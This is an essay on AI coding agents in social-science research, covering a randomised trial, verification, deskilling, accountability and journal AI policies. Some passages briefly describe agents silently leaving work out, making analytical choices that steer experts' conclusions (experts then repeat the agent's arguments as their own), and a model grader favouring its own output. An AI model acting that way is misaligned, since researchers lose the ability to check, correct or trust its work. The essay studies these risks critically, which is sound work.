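A researcher who approves a research design from an AI agent has to know enough to reject a bad one. Most researchers learned this by doing the work, often for years, and delegation takes away some of that practice. In return, they should produce more or better research. A randomised trial gives some evidence on output, while the evidence on skills comes from several smaller studies, most of them outside social science.

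### More projects, but no clear rise in papers

In March 2026, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers began the trial described in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). They recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists at universities in the United States and Canada, and followed 248 of them separately because they already used coding agents regularly. They divided the other 960 at random, department by department, into a treated group of 400 and a control group of 560. The treated group received a tutorial and two free months of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code. The team registered its outcomes and statistical models in advance and surveyed everyone again after three and six months.

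The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, reports these differences after six months:

| Outcome | Treated group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more |
| Papers posted, submitted or resubmitted | 3.5% more (95% confidence interval −6.4% to 14.5%) |
| Quality of papers, as graded by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.02 standard deviations higher |
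| Effort the papers would have taken a capable team with pre-2023 tools | 0.05 standard deviations higher |

The intervals for the last two outcomes also include zero. Anthropic's summary is that the treated researchers hadn't submitted or posted more papers. That is a little too strong, because the interval includes a rise of 14.5%. Six months is also a short time to start and finish a paper, so the extra projects may still turn into extra papers.

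The trial measures the effect of the offer rather than of constant use. By the end, 46% of the treated group used coding agents regularly, but so did 27% of the control group, who had started using them on their own. That overlap probably makes the estimates smaller than the effect of using an agent throughout. Some of the 14% increase may also come from a greater readiness to call something a project, since participants counted their own projects and knew whether they had received the gift.

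The grader was an Anthropic model, and models tend to favour their own output. That bias should have raised the scores of the group with more help from Claude, but those scores barely moved, which makes the choice of grader less of a concern. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study. According to 송, MIT's business school paid for the trial and Anthropic supplied the accounts and the tokens for the analysis. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but the registered plan left less room to pick favourable results, and the finding on papers does little to promote Claude.

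### Speeding up the step that was not holding people back

The treated researchers used AI more than the control group did for the technical stages in the middle of their work. They used it to clean data in 34% of their recent papers, compared with 25% in the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives other reasonable assumptions. The two groups used AI almost equally often to develop ideas and design studies.

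Among researchers who didn't use coding agents, 56% said obtaining data was a moderate or major constraint and 49% said the same of writing, compared with 34% for cleaning data and coding. In the treated group, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had gained time to think or write.

If coding takes two months of a ten-month project and an agent halves the coding time, the project still takes nine months. Software companies seem to have a similar problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity more than they raised the output of finished software. Code review became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

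Treated researchers who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial increased their output of papers by 23.6%, which fits this explanation. But the team hadn't registered that comparison in advance, so it deserves the same suspicion as any other result chosen from many.

Lyttelton and colleagues also suspect that people tried a narrower range of tasks because Claude Code ran in a terminal, a window for typed commands, which encourages people to ask for code more than for help finding a dataset or drafting a discussion. The trial didn't test this, and a friendlier interface might produce a different pattern.

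### Why the early adopters' output is weak evidence

Even without free subscriptions, regular use rose from 20% of those surveyed outside the treated group in March 2026 to 40% in October. The 248 early adopters looked more productive than the control group, starting 24% more projects and posting or submitting 27% more papers, which the grader scored 0.28 standard deviations higher.

These researchers chose to use the agents, so their higher output may not be due to the agents. Suppose the ten most energetic people in a department write four papers a year and everyone else writes three. If those ten adopt a tool that does nothing, they will still write a third more papers than their colleagues. Controlling for discipline and career stage doesn't remove the problem, because researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage still differ in energy, money and taste for new methods.

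The randomised comparison suggests that much of the adopters' 27% lead was there already, since the upper end of its interval for papers is only 14.5%. It doesn't prove this, because fewer than half of the treated researchers were regular users by the end, whereas the adopters used AI at more stages of research and had more practice. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* that the adopters may also have had better resources or more tractable problems.

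### The verification gap

More projects mean more work to check. Zhang, the sociologist, argues that checking an agent's work takes the same expertise as doing it. If that is right, a researcher who delegates an analysis because it is too difficult can't tell whether the agent did it well (the verification gap). Zhang's term "vibe researching" suggests the danger of accepting unchecked work, because it comes from "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's name for describing a program to an AI and accepting the code without reading the changes.

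Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist, divides knowledge work into production, verification and judgement. Production is whether we can make the output at all, verification is whether it is correct, and judgement is whether it is what we wanted. AI has made production much cheaper. Zhang's claim runs verification and judgement together, and it fares differently with each:

| What has to be checked | What the checker needs | Easier than doing the work? |
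|---|---|---|
| A reference | The matching database entry, and a copy of the paper to see whether it supports the sentence | Yes |
| A regression table | The data, and the code or a second program written independently | Yes, for mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| The assumption that two groups of regions were comparable | Knowledge of why some of them adopted the policy | Hardly |
| A theme drawn from interviews | Enough of the transcripts to notice what the theme leaves out | Hardly |
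| The claim that immigration "does not undermine" support | A view of how large a fall would matter | No |

A student who couldn't write a literature review can still find out that a reference in one doesn't exist. But to check a theme drawn from interviews, someone has to read so many of them that they repeat most of the original work.

*What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, 2026) shows how much a researcher can do with the easier checks. It describes a report on six American programmes that subsidise broadband. The report took about two weeks instead of the year it would once have taken with a research assistant. Claude assembled the data, wrote and ran the code, and drafted text. Wallsten chose the questions, designs and comparison groups, reviewed the results at each step, and read some of the code but not all of it.

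OpenAI's Codex then wrote its own code to re-estimate the regressions. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two were rounding errors. This is strong evidence that the regressions were carried out as planned. It is weaker evidence that the data were right, because Codex started from the files Claude had assembled, although it also checked substantial parts of their construction against the written methods. It is no evidence that the unfunded areas were a fair comparison for the funded ones. Readers depend on Wallsten's knowledge of broadband policy for that judgement.

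Rerunning code can also miss errors, because a faulty program gives the same wrong answer each time. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) cites an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. The auditors could computationally reproduce 85% of the articles, yet found substantive coding errors in 26. The paper also cites a test of econometric tasks in which agents got 79% of results right, and 97% once they could run and revise their own code. In every remaining failure, the code ran and returned wrong numbers. Better agents may therefore make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to notice.

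Some of the expertise needed for such checks can be built into software. Singh and colleagues at the World Bank turned their team's code-review checklists into instructions for an agent, with more than 60 checks. For example, the agent catches a comment that describes one kind of standard error above code that computes another. In a small trial package, it found all three planted errors of this sort. It also marks which problems it can fix, which need a fact from the researcher, and which it must leave alone because they require an analytical judgement, such as how to define the sample. Zhang's claim holds best for this last group.

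Omissions are also hard to check. The political scientist Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, warns that an author who hands over execution may not know what the computer has done or has "chosen" not to do. Checking every table in a paper doesn't show whether the agent left one out.

Too much material can also overwhelm a capable checker. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied financial analysts after the data service FactSet added generative AI in 2023. Reports linked to the service drew on 26% more distinct sources and used 21% more analytical methods. But the analysts' forecasts became relatively less accurate when they had more information to process. A machine-learning model given the same inputs showed no such decline, which suggests the analysts were the bottleneck. A social scientist who receives forty robustness checks instead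 of four may have the same difficulty.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how to code

"The same expertise" could mean programming skill or knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps to separate the two. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

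Claude rated each user's expertise at the task in hand, so an accountant who knew exactly what a script had to reconcile could count as an expert without knowing the programming language. A session was a "verified success" if the user achieved the goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's own confirmation. The comparisons below adjust for the kind and value of the work:

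| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Occupation mattered much less than understanding the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Most of the benefit came with a working grasp of the subject, and deep mastery added only a little. So a social scientist who programs badly may lose little by delegating the code if they understand the problem, but even a good programmer may lose a lot without that understanding.

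These figures measure whether tasks were finished, not whether the results were correct. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that treated 999,996 as an income could still count as a verified success if the script ran and the user was pleased. Since novices are less likely to notice such a mistake, the true gap between novices and experts may be wider than the table shows.

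### Experts who follow the agent's choice

Earlier experiments tested whether people accept AI's mistakes. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work than those without it. On a task designed so that the model would get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models fail on different tasks. Many research choices also have no right answer, so this kind of error can't be measured in them.

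*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this second kind of choice in October 2026. The researchers asked 50 people who practise causal inference to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with help from Claude Code. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the analysts had to choose, for example, between crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost, and between difference-in-differences and an adjusted comparison of levels. Both options in each choice were defensible. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

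They went with the agent's side in 86% of the four analytical decisions, when chance alone would give 50%. The researchers had registered four measures:

| Measure | Effect of the agent's lean |
|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 percentage points (p < 0.001) |
| Switching from a side already taken | 53 points (p < 0.001) |
| Final policy recommendation | 17 points (p = 0.069) |
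| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points (p = 0.110) |

The agent's opinion of the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect (third row). But the way the agent leaned on the analytical decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The earlier choices had largely settled the verdict by the time the analysts reached it. A researcher who delegates those choices and keeps only the conclusion would likewise have little left to decide.

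Following the agent wasn't a mistake in any of these cases, and the analysts may have done so because they found its arguments good. The cooperative was imaginary, so nobody's reputation depended on the result. The design also can't show whether a confident human colleague would have had less influence. But the analysts' account of their own reasoning should worry researchers. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

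The analysts were making the decisions and could defend them, so this is different from the fatigue of someone clicking through too many requests. The second row also weakens the case for forming a view before consulting the agent, because taking a side first didn't protect the analysts much once the agent argued for the other. Writing down the choice and the reasons for it might work better, though the trial didn't test that. Researchers could also have one agent argue for each option, so that they hear the case for all of them.

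### What people learn from work an agent does

Delegation may also stop people from learning to check AI's work. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half used an AI assistant and half worked by hand, and all took a quiz afterwards without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a person needs to check an agent's code. This is probably because people who worked by hand ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

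How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well:

| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked the AI a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
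| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The last row is weak evidence at best, because it covers only two people and the engineers chose these approaches themselves. More curious engineers may both ask more questions and learn more. The trial also doesn't measure how a year of delegating to an agent affects an economist, since the engineers used a sidebar assistant and took the quiz minutes after the task. But the randomised difference of 17 points is large for such a short task.

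In a 2021 article on AI in management, Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski described how losing skills to automation might lead to more automation. When an organisation automates a task, the people who used to do it lose the skill. Soon nobody can judge the system's work well or take the task back, so automating the next task looks more attractive than reviving the old skill. In a laboratory, this cycle could begin with labelling survey answers. If nobody has read the answers against the codebook for three years, nobody will notice that the model takes sarcasm literally or see a reason to start reading again.

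The trial with engineers supports one step in this argument, that people learn less from work they hand over. It doesn't show that experienced people forget what they know, or that their employers respond by delegating more. Some skills are also safe to lose. Few social scientists can invert a large matrix by hand, but this doesn't make their regressions worse, because the software that does it is reliable and easy to test. The argument is strongest for skills that people still need for checks a test can't do. Raisch and Krakowski recommended combining automation with work that people and machines do together, so that people keep using their skills.

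### Illusions of understanding

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, because a tool supplies fluent explanations or accurate predictions. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones the tool can test. And they may think the tool is objective when it reflects the outlook of its makers and the views in its training data.

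The analysts who worked for the farming cooperative are a partial example. They remembered most of their decisions accurately but were much less aware of where their reasons came from. A coin flip had decided which way the agent leaned, and an agent with the opposite lean would have supplied opposite reasons. The second illusion is harder to demonstrate. In the trial with social scientists, the extra use of AI was concentrated on coding and analysis, which does not necessarily change the questions people ask.

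One fair objection is that researchers relied on others' work without fully checking it long before AI. A professor who puts a research assistant's table into a paper may never have opened the code, and co-authors routinely rely on parts of a paper they couldn't have written. An agent is in some ways easier to question than an assistant, since it will explain any line of code at any hour and can run the analysis a skeptic proposes. Researchers can also use agents to map many defensible analyses, which should make them less likely to believe they have considered everything when they haven't.

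The objection is good for individual studies, but Messeri and Crockett were also concerned about the whole field, where the comparison with assistants is less convincing. Assistants sometimes object to what they are asked to do, and they don't all object to the same things. Researchers who consult the same model may all get the same persuasive argument for the same outcome measure, and each will remember the choice as their own.

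### What students and assistants should still do by hand

Many social scientists learned to check work as research assistants, which is the job that agents do best. Wallsten writes that AI complemented the expert and replaced the intermediary, in this case the research assistant. Agents scored between 77% and 81% on the assessment that Singh and colleagues use to hire assistants. Zhang calls the effect on graduate training a "pedagogical crisis". Emory University invited Goldsmith-Pinkham to speak on whether AI will replace research and teaching assistants.

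Universities could respond by making students do everything by hand, but much of that work teaches little. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's terms, production is worth a student's time when it builds the ability to verify or to judge. Some tasks do this better than others:

| Task to do by hand at least once | What it teaches |
|---|---|
| Clean a messy survey file and join it to country data | Where rows disappear and odd codes hide |
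| Label a few hundred texts with a codebook | Where a definition is vague |
| Rebuild a published result from the methods section, without the code | How many choices an article leaves out |
| Find out why one region adopted a policy and its neighbour did not | What it takes to defend a comparison |
| Conduct and transcribe some interviews | What a transcript loses |

A student who has joined two files wrongly and spent a day finding the mistake will probably remember to count the rows when an agent joins files. Formatting references, restyling charts and translating code from Stata to R teach much less, and students can delegate them to an agent from the first day. Having students label data themselves can also help the project, because a student who has learned the codebook well can supply the expert labels for correcting a model's errors.

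Students can also use agents and still learn. They can write their own version first and compare it with the agent's, or ask a colleague to plant errors in a script and then try to find them. The trial with engineers suggests that students should avoid letting AI do the debugging in particular.

Professors and students have little incentive to keep up training in which students do research tasks by hand. A professor who can finish a project in two weeks with AI gains little from a slower one with a research assistant, and a student who cleans data by hand competes for jobs with others who don't. Departments therefore can't rely on individual supervisors to provide this training. They could require students to complete one replication by hand for the degree, or examine them on code they did not write. Funders could pay for research assistants as training rather than as labour.

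### Who gains and who is left out

Use of coding agents is uneven so far. In Anthropic's survey before the trial, 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used them regularly, but only 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers did. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. People with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as people with typically female names, and the gap remained among researchers in the same discipline and career stage. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than others. The survey recruited people for a study that offered free accounts, so the rates for all social scientists are probably lower.

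Zhang expects an "AI productivity premium" that will widen the gap between those who have these tools and those who don't. This is partly because of price. Two months of Claude Max cost about $200, which a professor with a grant can afford much more easily than a doctoral student without one. After the free months, 31% of the treated group paid to continue, while 14% of the control group bought the subscription.

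But it isn't clear that the premium exists yet, because the trial found no definite rise in papers. Agents could also narrow some gaps. A lecturer at a small college who never had an assistant now has something close to one, and Singh and colleagues point out that AI review gives careful code checking to people without an expert colleague. The lecturer gains more than a professor who already had a team, and the students who would have been on that team most clearly lose out.

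Most respondents expected AI to help individual researchers more than the field. On a ten-point scale, 88% rated its effect on writing publishable papers above 5, and 70% were more hopeful about that effect than about its effect on social science as a whole.

Free accounts alone won't do much to even out the benefits of AI across disciplines. The trial offered a subscription and a tutorial to people who had volunteered for a study of AI, and more than half of them were not regular users six months later. A department that wants its education researchers to benefit as much as its economists will probably have to pay for continuing access and for someone to work with them on their own data.

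## Decisions that stay human because someone must answer for them

A researcher may keep a task because a machine does it worse, or because a person ought to do it even if a machine does it equally well. The first reason lasts only until a better model arrives. In 2023, for example, researchers had good reason not to let a chatbot compile their references, but that reason has mostly gone. The second reason is about responsibility, so it doesn't depend on how good the model is. A defendant could reasonably object to a machine's verdict even if the machine was right as often as a jury.

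These decisions may not always stay human, because responsibility depends on laws, contracts and customs, which people can change. Companies can own property and face lawsuits only because lawmakers decided that they could. Lawmakers could give AI agents a similar status, but the agents would not gain it by scoring well on a benchmark.

### Someone to question and sanction

Authorship is the clearest case. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) stated that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. It also isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations some social science journals also follow, expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of AI by Authors* gives a similar reason for not accepting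 AI as an author and adds that hiding the use of AI may count as misconduct.

Taking responsibility means at least answering questions and bearing the consequences. If a reader asks why a paper on immigration measures the flow of immigrants and not the stock, an agent with no record of the original session can only give a plausible reason, which may not be why it made the choice. Sanctions are a bigger problem. Under Economic History Review's *EHR AI Policy* (2026), authors who misuse AI risk rejection, a formal letter of censure, exclusion from the society's events and the loss of their membership, but an agent has no membership to lose. A journal could ban the model, but that would hurt every researcher who had used it properly as well as its developer.

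A common objection is that a signature means little if the person signing doesn't understand the work. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) describes interviews with the groups that wrote ten papers a large AI conference had rejected without review. Only one group answered all the questions about its own paper, while the others struggled or never completed an interview. These papers were not typical, but the interviews show that a human name on a paper doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain the work.

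Even signing as a formality gives people a reason to be careful, as when a company director signs accounts that somebody else prepared. But a signature doesn't explain the work to readers, and many signatories can't check it themselves. Editors could therefore question authors for ten minutes before accepting a paper, for example about why they chose particular comparison regions. The answers would probably reveal more than a signed declaration.

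Another objection is that people are biased too, as the dispute over the 73 teams' politics illustrates. This is a good reply to the claim that people should keep a decision because they judge better, but biased people can still answer for what they did. If an agent chooses control variables more sensibly than a researcher would, the researcher can adopt its choice, but needs to defend it with reasons beyond the fact that the agent made it.

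There is also a limit to how many papers one person can answer for. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) refers to reports of scholars who write more than 200 papers a year. Since 4 November 2026, nobody may author or co-author more than three submissions to the journal in any twelve months, though they can request a waiver for a fourth. The editors introduced the cap to protect reviewers after submissions rose 19% in a year, not to test whether authors understand their papers. But a scholar with twenty manuscripts now has to choose which three to submit to the journal under their name.

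### What participants agreed to

Study participants agree to deal with particular people and institutions. Suppose the woman who told an interviewer that her town was full had signed a form saying that only a university team would read the transcript. The team would break that promise by uploading the transcript to an AI company, even if the agent interpreted her words perfectly and nobody ever misused them.

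The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) advise researchers not to give other people's personal data to an external AI system unless those people have consented and the researcher has a clear purpose. Another legal basis can sometimes replace consent. The Commission also recommends that institutions run AI tools under their own control where possible, so researchers can analyse confidential data without sending it to an outside company.

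Ethics boards approve a particular plan for handling data. In the United States, a team that wants to have an AI agent read its transcripts partway through a study will usually need the board to approve the change. Removing names from the transcripts may not be enough to anonymize them, since a job, an age and the date a clinic closed can identify someone in a small town. The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* requires authors to state whether they obtained ethics board approval and, if they didn't, to explain why.

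A new study can still ask participants to agree to AI analysis, or even to an interview with a chatbot. But the researcher has to keep the promises in the consent form and handle any requests to withdraw. Those requests may be impossible to honour if a company has already used the transcript to train a model.

### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a researcher who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. On this view, accepting a hypothesis involves an ethical judgement as well as a statistical one.

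Suppose a government is considering a programme to maintain support for unemployment benefits in towns with many immigrants. Given the evidence, the probability that the programme works is p. Recommending a programme that doesn't work costs four units, rejecting one that works costs one unit, and correct advice costs nothing. The expected costs are:

recommending: 4 × (1 − p)

rejecting: 1 × p

Recommending does less expected harm when 4(1 − p) is less than p, which means when p is above 0.8. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold drops to 0.5.

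| Probability that the programme works | Expected cost of rejecting | Expected cost of recommending, equal costs | Expected cost of recommending, four-to-one costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At 70%, an adviser who thinks the mistakes equally costly should recommend the programme, and one who thinks a wrong recommendation four times as costly should not. They agree completely about the evidence, so an agent can't settle their disagreement by analysing the data better. (The percentages are probabilities that the programme works, which a p-value doesn't provide.)

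The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, since they could report the 70% and leave the decision to the government. Rudner had already answered that reporting 70% means accepting the claim that the probability is 70%, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of Steele's case concerns how advisers have to communicate their results. If officials want to hear "likely" or "unlikely", for example, someone has to decide where a borderline result belongs.

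Values also matter before there is any result to report. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas argues against the idea that scientists should keep values out of their reasoning altogether. Much of her work concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, which also arises when researchers collect and classify data. Suppose an agent labels 10,000 survey answers about benefits, and 500 of them are ambiguous, mostly from towns with many immigrants. Counting those 500 as support makes the study more likely to miss a real fall in support, while counting them as opposition makes it more likely to report a fall that didn't happen. The agent has to handle them somehow, even if the researcher hasn't considered which mistake would be worse.

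Douglas thinks values can affect how much evidence a researcher demands but shouldn't decide the result, because wanting a hypothesis to be true is no evidence for it. By that standard, a researcher may tell an agent to require strong evidence before reporting that immigration causes harm, but not to select whatever result makes it look harmful.

### Giving an agent the values in advance

If a researcher can write down that one mistake is four times as bad as another, an agent can apply that ratio, and a short script would apply it more consistently than a person. But someone still has to choose the ratio, and people who pay for the programme may choose a different one from people who depend on benefits.

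The researcher has no special authority to decide for officials and voters how much worse a wrong recommendation would be than a wrong rejection. A paper can report the cost ratio at which the advice changes, so that they can apply their own values. If there is a 70% chance that recommending the programme is right, that ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. The government should then recommend the programme only if a wrong recommendation would cost less than 2.3 times as much as a wrong rejection. The agent can also run the analysis with the ambiguous answers counted both ways and report whether this changes the probability enough to matter.

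An agent could go further and estimate the ratio from a survey of the public. That would be useful, but someone would have to decide whose answers count and whether a majority should settle the question. People who can't vote, including many immigrants, might suffer much of the harm from a mistake.

Values stated in advance also fail when a study finds something nobody expected. Suppose the agent finds that the programme increases support for benefits but also increases hostility towards immigrants. A ratio that compares only two mistakes about benefits doesn't cover the hostility. The researcher should tell the agent to stop and ask when this happens, instead of choosing its own way to weigh the two effects.

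### Deciding what automation is for

Research also uses money and attention that could go to other questions. An agent with access to survey archives might produce a hundred studies of attitudes to immigrants before anyone looks at how benefits offices treat immigrants. The archives can't show which subject matters more to a society.

Crockett argues that social scientists should decide what automation is for and protect their "epistemic agency", roughly their control over scientific judgement. The argument is largely about who owns the tools. AI companies don't fully disclose their training data, and they adjust their models for commercial reasons, so researchers can't vet a model properly or count on getting the same output later. As public funding becomes scarce, social scientists also turn to the technology industry for money, which Crockett expects to favour questions that technology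 companies like. A study of how automated hiring harms immigrants, for instance, might struggle to find a sponsor.

Crockett recommends building tools for specific scientific tasks, insisting on open-source models with clear documentation, requiring colleagues to be more open about industry funding, and encouraging research independent of it. A researcher could keep a fixed copy of an open model and rerun it years later, but the copy would still have the habits of analysis the model learned in training. Governments and foundations also steer research, so avoiding industry funding wouldn't make research free of outside influence.

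Crockett also considers AI companies' claims about their products overhyped. That part of the essay has held up least well, since agents can now carry out much of a quantitative study. But the argument about control doesn't depend on it. If anything, a more capable model gives its owner more influence over which studies researchers do and how they do them.

Hall and Myers raise a different possibility, that the quality of a research question is what the economist Alex Imas might call a "relational good", something people value because a person made it. People may value a handwritten letter this way even when a computer could have written a better one. If research questions are similar, a model couldn't replace the person who asks them, however good its proposals.

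Hall and Myers present this as a possibility, not a finding. They point out that their graders disagreed about the quality of questions, but a vague standard would also produce disagreement. The graders also didn't know which proposals came from models, so a preference for human authors can't explain their choices. A direct test would randomly assign human and AI labels to the same questions. If graders preferred the questions with human labels, this would show that people have the preference, but not that research policy should follow it.

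A research question matters because somebody needs the answer. Residents who want to know why benefit claims take longer in their town have a reason to care about it, whether a researcher or an AI agent words the question. An agent could discover their concern by reading local complaints, but people would still have to decide whether it deserves funding more than other people's concerns do.

### What journals and public bodies reserve for people

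Journals largely agree that authors must be people, but not on which parts of the work they must do themselves. The *American Journal of Political Science* has changed its rules on this twice. In June 2025, the editors' *AJPS AI Policy* (Reiter and Berinsky 2025) told authors to avoid using AI to write substantial elements of a manuscript, such as the literature review. In April 2026, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky 2026) added the theoretical framework and the interpretation of results to those elements.

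The American Journal of Political Science removed the list from its AI policy in August 2026. The current *AJPS AI Policy* lets authors use AI as a companion to all their work, but they "must not use AI as a replacement for their own judgment". They have to declare any use that shaped the research, including its design, and editors can reject a paper if they don't. The announcement, *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026), describes sharp divisions among political scientists. Some welcome AI for generating theories, while others oppose almost any use beyond copyediting.

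A month later, the Economic History Review, which Wiley also publishes, set a much stricter policy. It lets authors use AI to collect and clean data, write code and run statistics, but not to write the paper, draw conclusions, or develop the substance of the argument or analysis. This distinction is hard to apply, because an agent that runs a permitted regression may also choose whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow. An author could therefore follow the rule about prose and still leave the most important decision in the paper to AI.

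Other bodies are also trying to keep judgement with humans without listing every task. The Academy of Management's *AOM Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* includes the principle that AI must never replace human judgement or accountability. 澎湃新闻's *期刊《中国经济问题》发布AI使用规范* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese economics journal 中国经济问题 barred AI from replacing authors in substantive research. The International Political Science Association generally limits AI to brainstorming, formatting and improving language, but also allows it for data analysis.

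Many sociology journals follow the rules of their publisher, SAGE. Authors may use AI to help with literature reviews, translation and code if they report it, according to slides from the dental research association IADR that cite SAGE's policy. Editors in the field have had little evidence about what authors do with AI, so Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) surveyed authors from 50 sociology journals in *Generative AI in Sociological Research*.

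The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, leave far more to researchers' discretion:

| Rules | Date | Reserved for people | Open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | February 2023 | Authorship | Writing, images, data collection and analysis, if disclosed |
| ICMJE | January 2026 | Authorship and responsibility for AI output | Help with producing the paper, if disclosed |
| European Commission | May 2026 | Authorship; assessing papers and grant proposals | Literature reviews, research gaps, hypotheses and interpretation, if disclosed |
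| American Journal of Political Science | August 2026 | Authorship and the authors' own judgement | Help with text, data, code, analysis and design, if disclosed |
| Economic History Review | September 2026 | Writing, argument and conclusions | Data collection, cleaning, code and statistics |
| American Economic Review | In force in September 2026 | Authorship; reading and evaluating papers under review | Help with preparing the manuscript, if briefly described |
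| IPSA | Undated | Authorship and, generally, creating the content | Language, brainstorming and data analysis; disclosure strongly recommended |

Rules for reviewers are usually stricter than rules for authors, partly because manuscripts are confidential. The two Wiley journals forbid reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools. The *American Economic Review* lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and the tool guarantees not to train on the manuscript, but it expects the report to reflect the reviewer's own careful reading. The Commission wants funders to keep AI out of scientific assessment altogether.

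Running the model on the journal's own computers would largely solve the confidentiality problem, but it would not answer the objection that authors are owed a person's judgement. AI reviewers are good at finding errors, so a complete ban means that some errors will be missed. Authors can catch many of these by having an agent check their paper before they submit it.

Authors can break a disclosure rule without having seen it. Goldsmith-Pinkham looked at the top 50 economics journals and found that 34 had only a publisher-level policy and four had no public requirement that a search could find. Disclosure may also put honest authors at a disadvantage, since the European Commission cites evidence that assessors can give writing a lower score when they know the author used AI.

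Goldsmith-Pinkham asks what decision a disclosure is supposed to help someone make. A model's name and version may help another researcher repeat the work, but a reader can't learn from them whom to question about it. A more useful disclosure for the immigration study would list the choices that could change the conclusion, such as the measure of immigration, the countries and the rule for reaching a verdict. For each choice, it would record whether the agent proposed it and name the author who will defend it.
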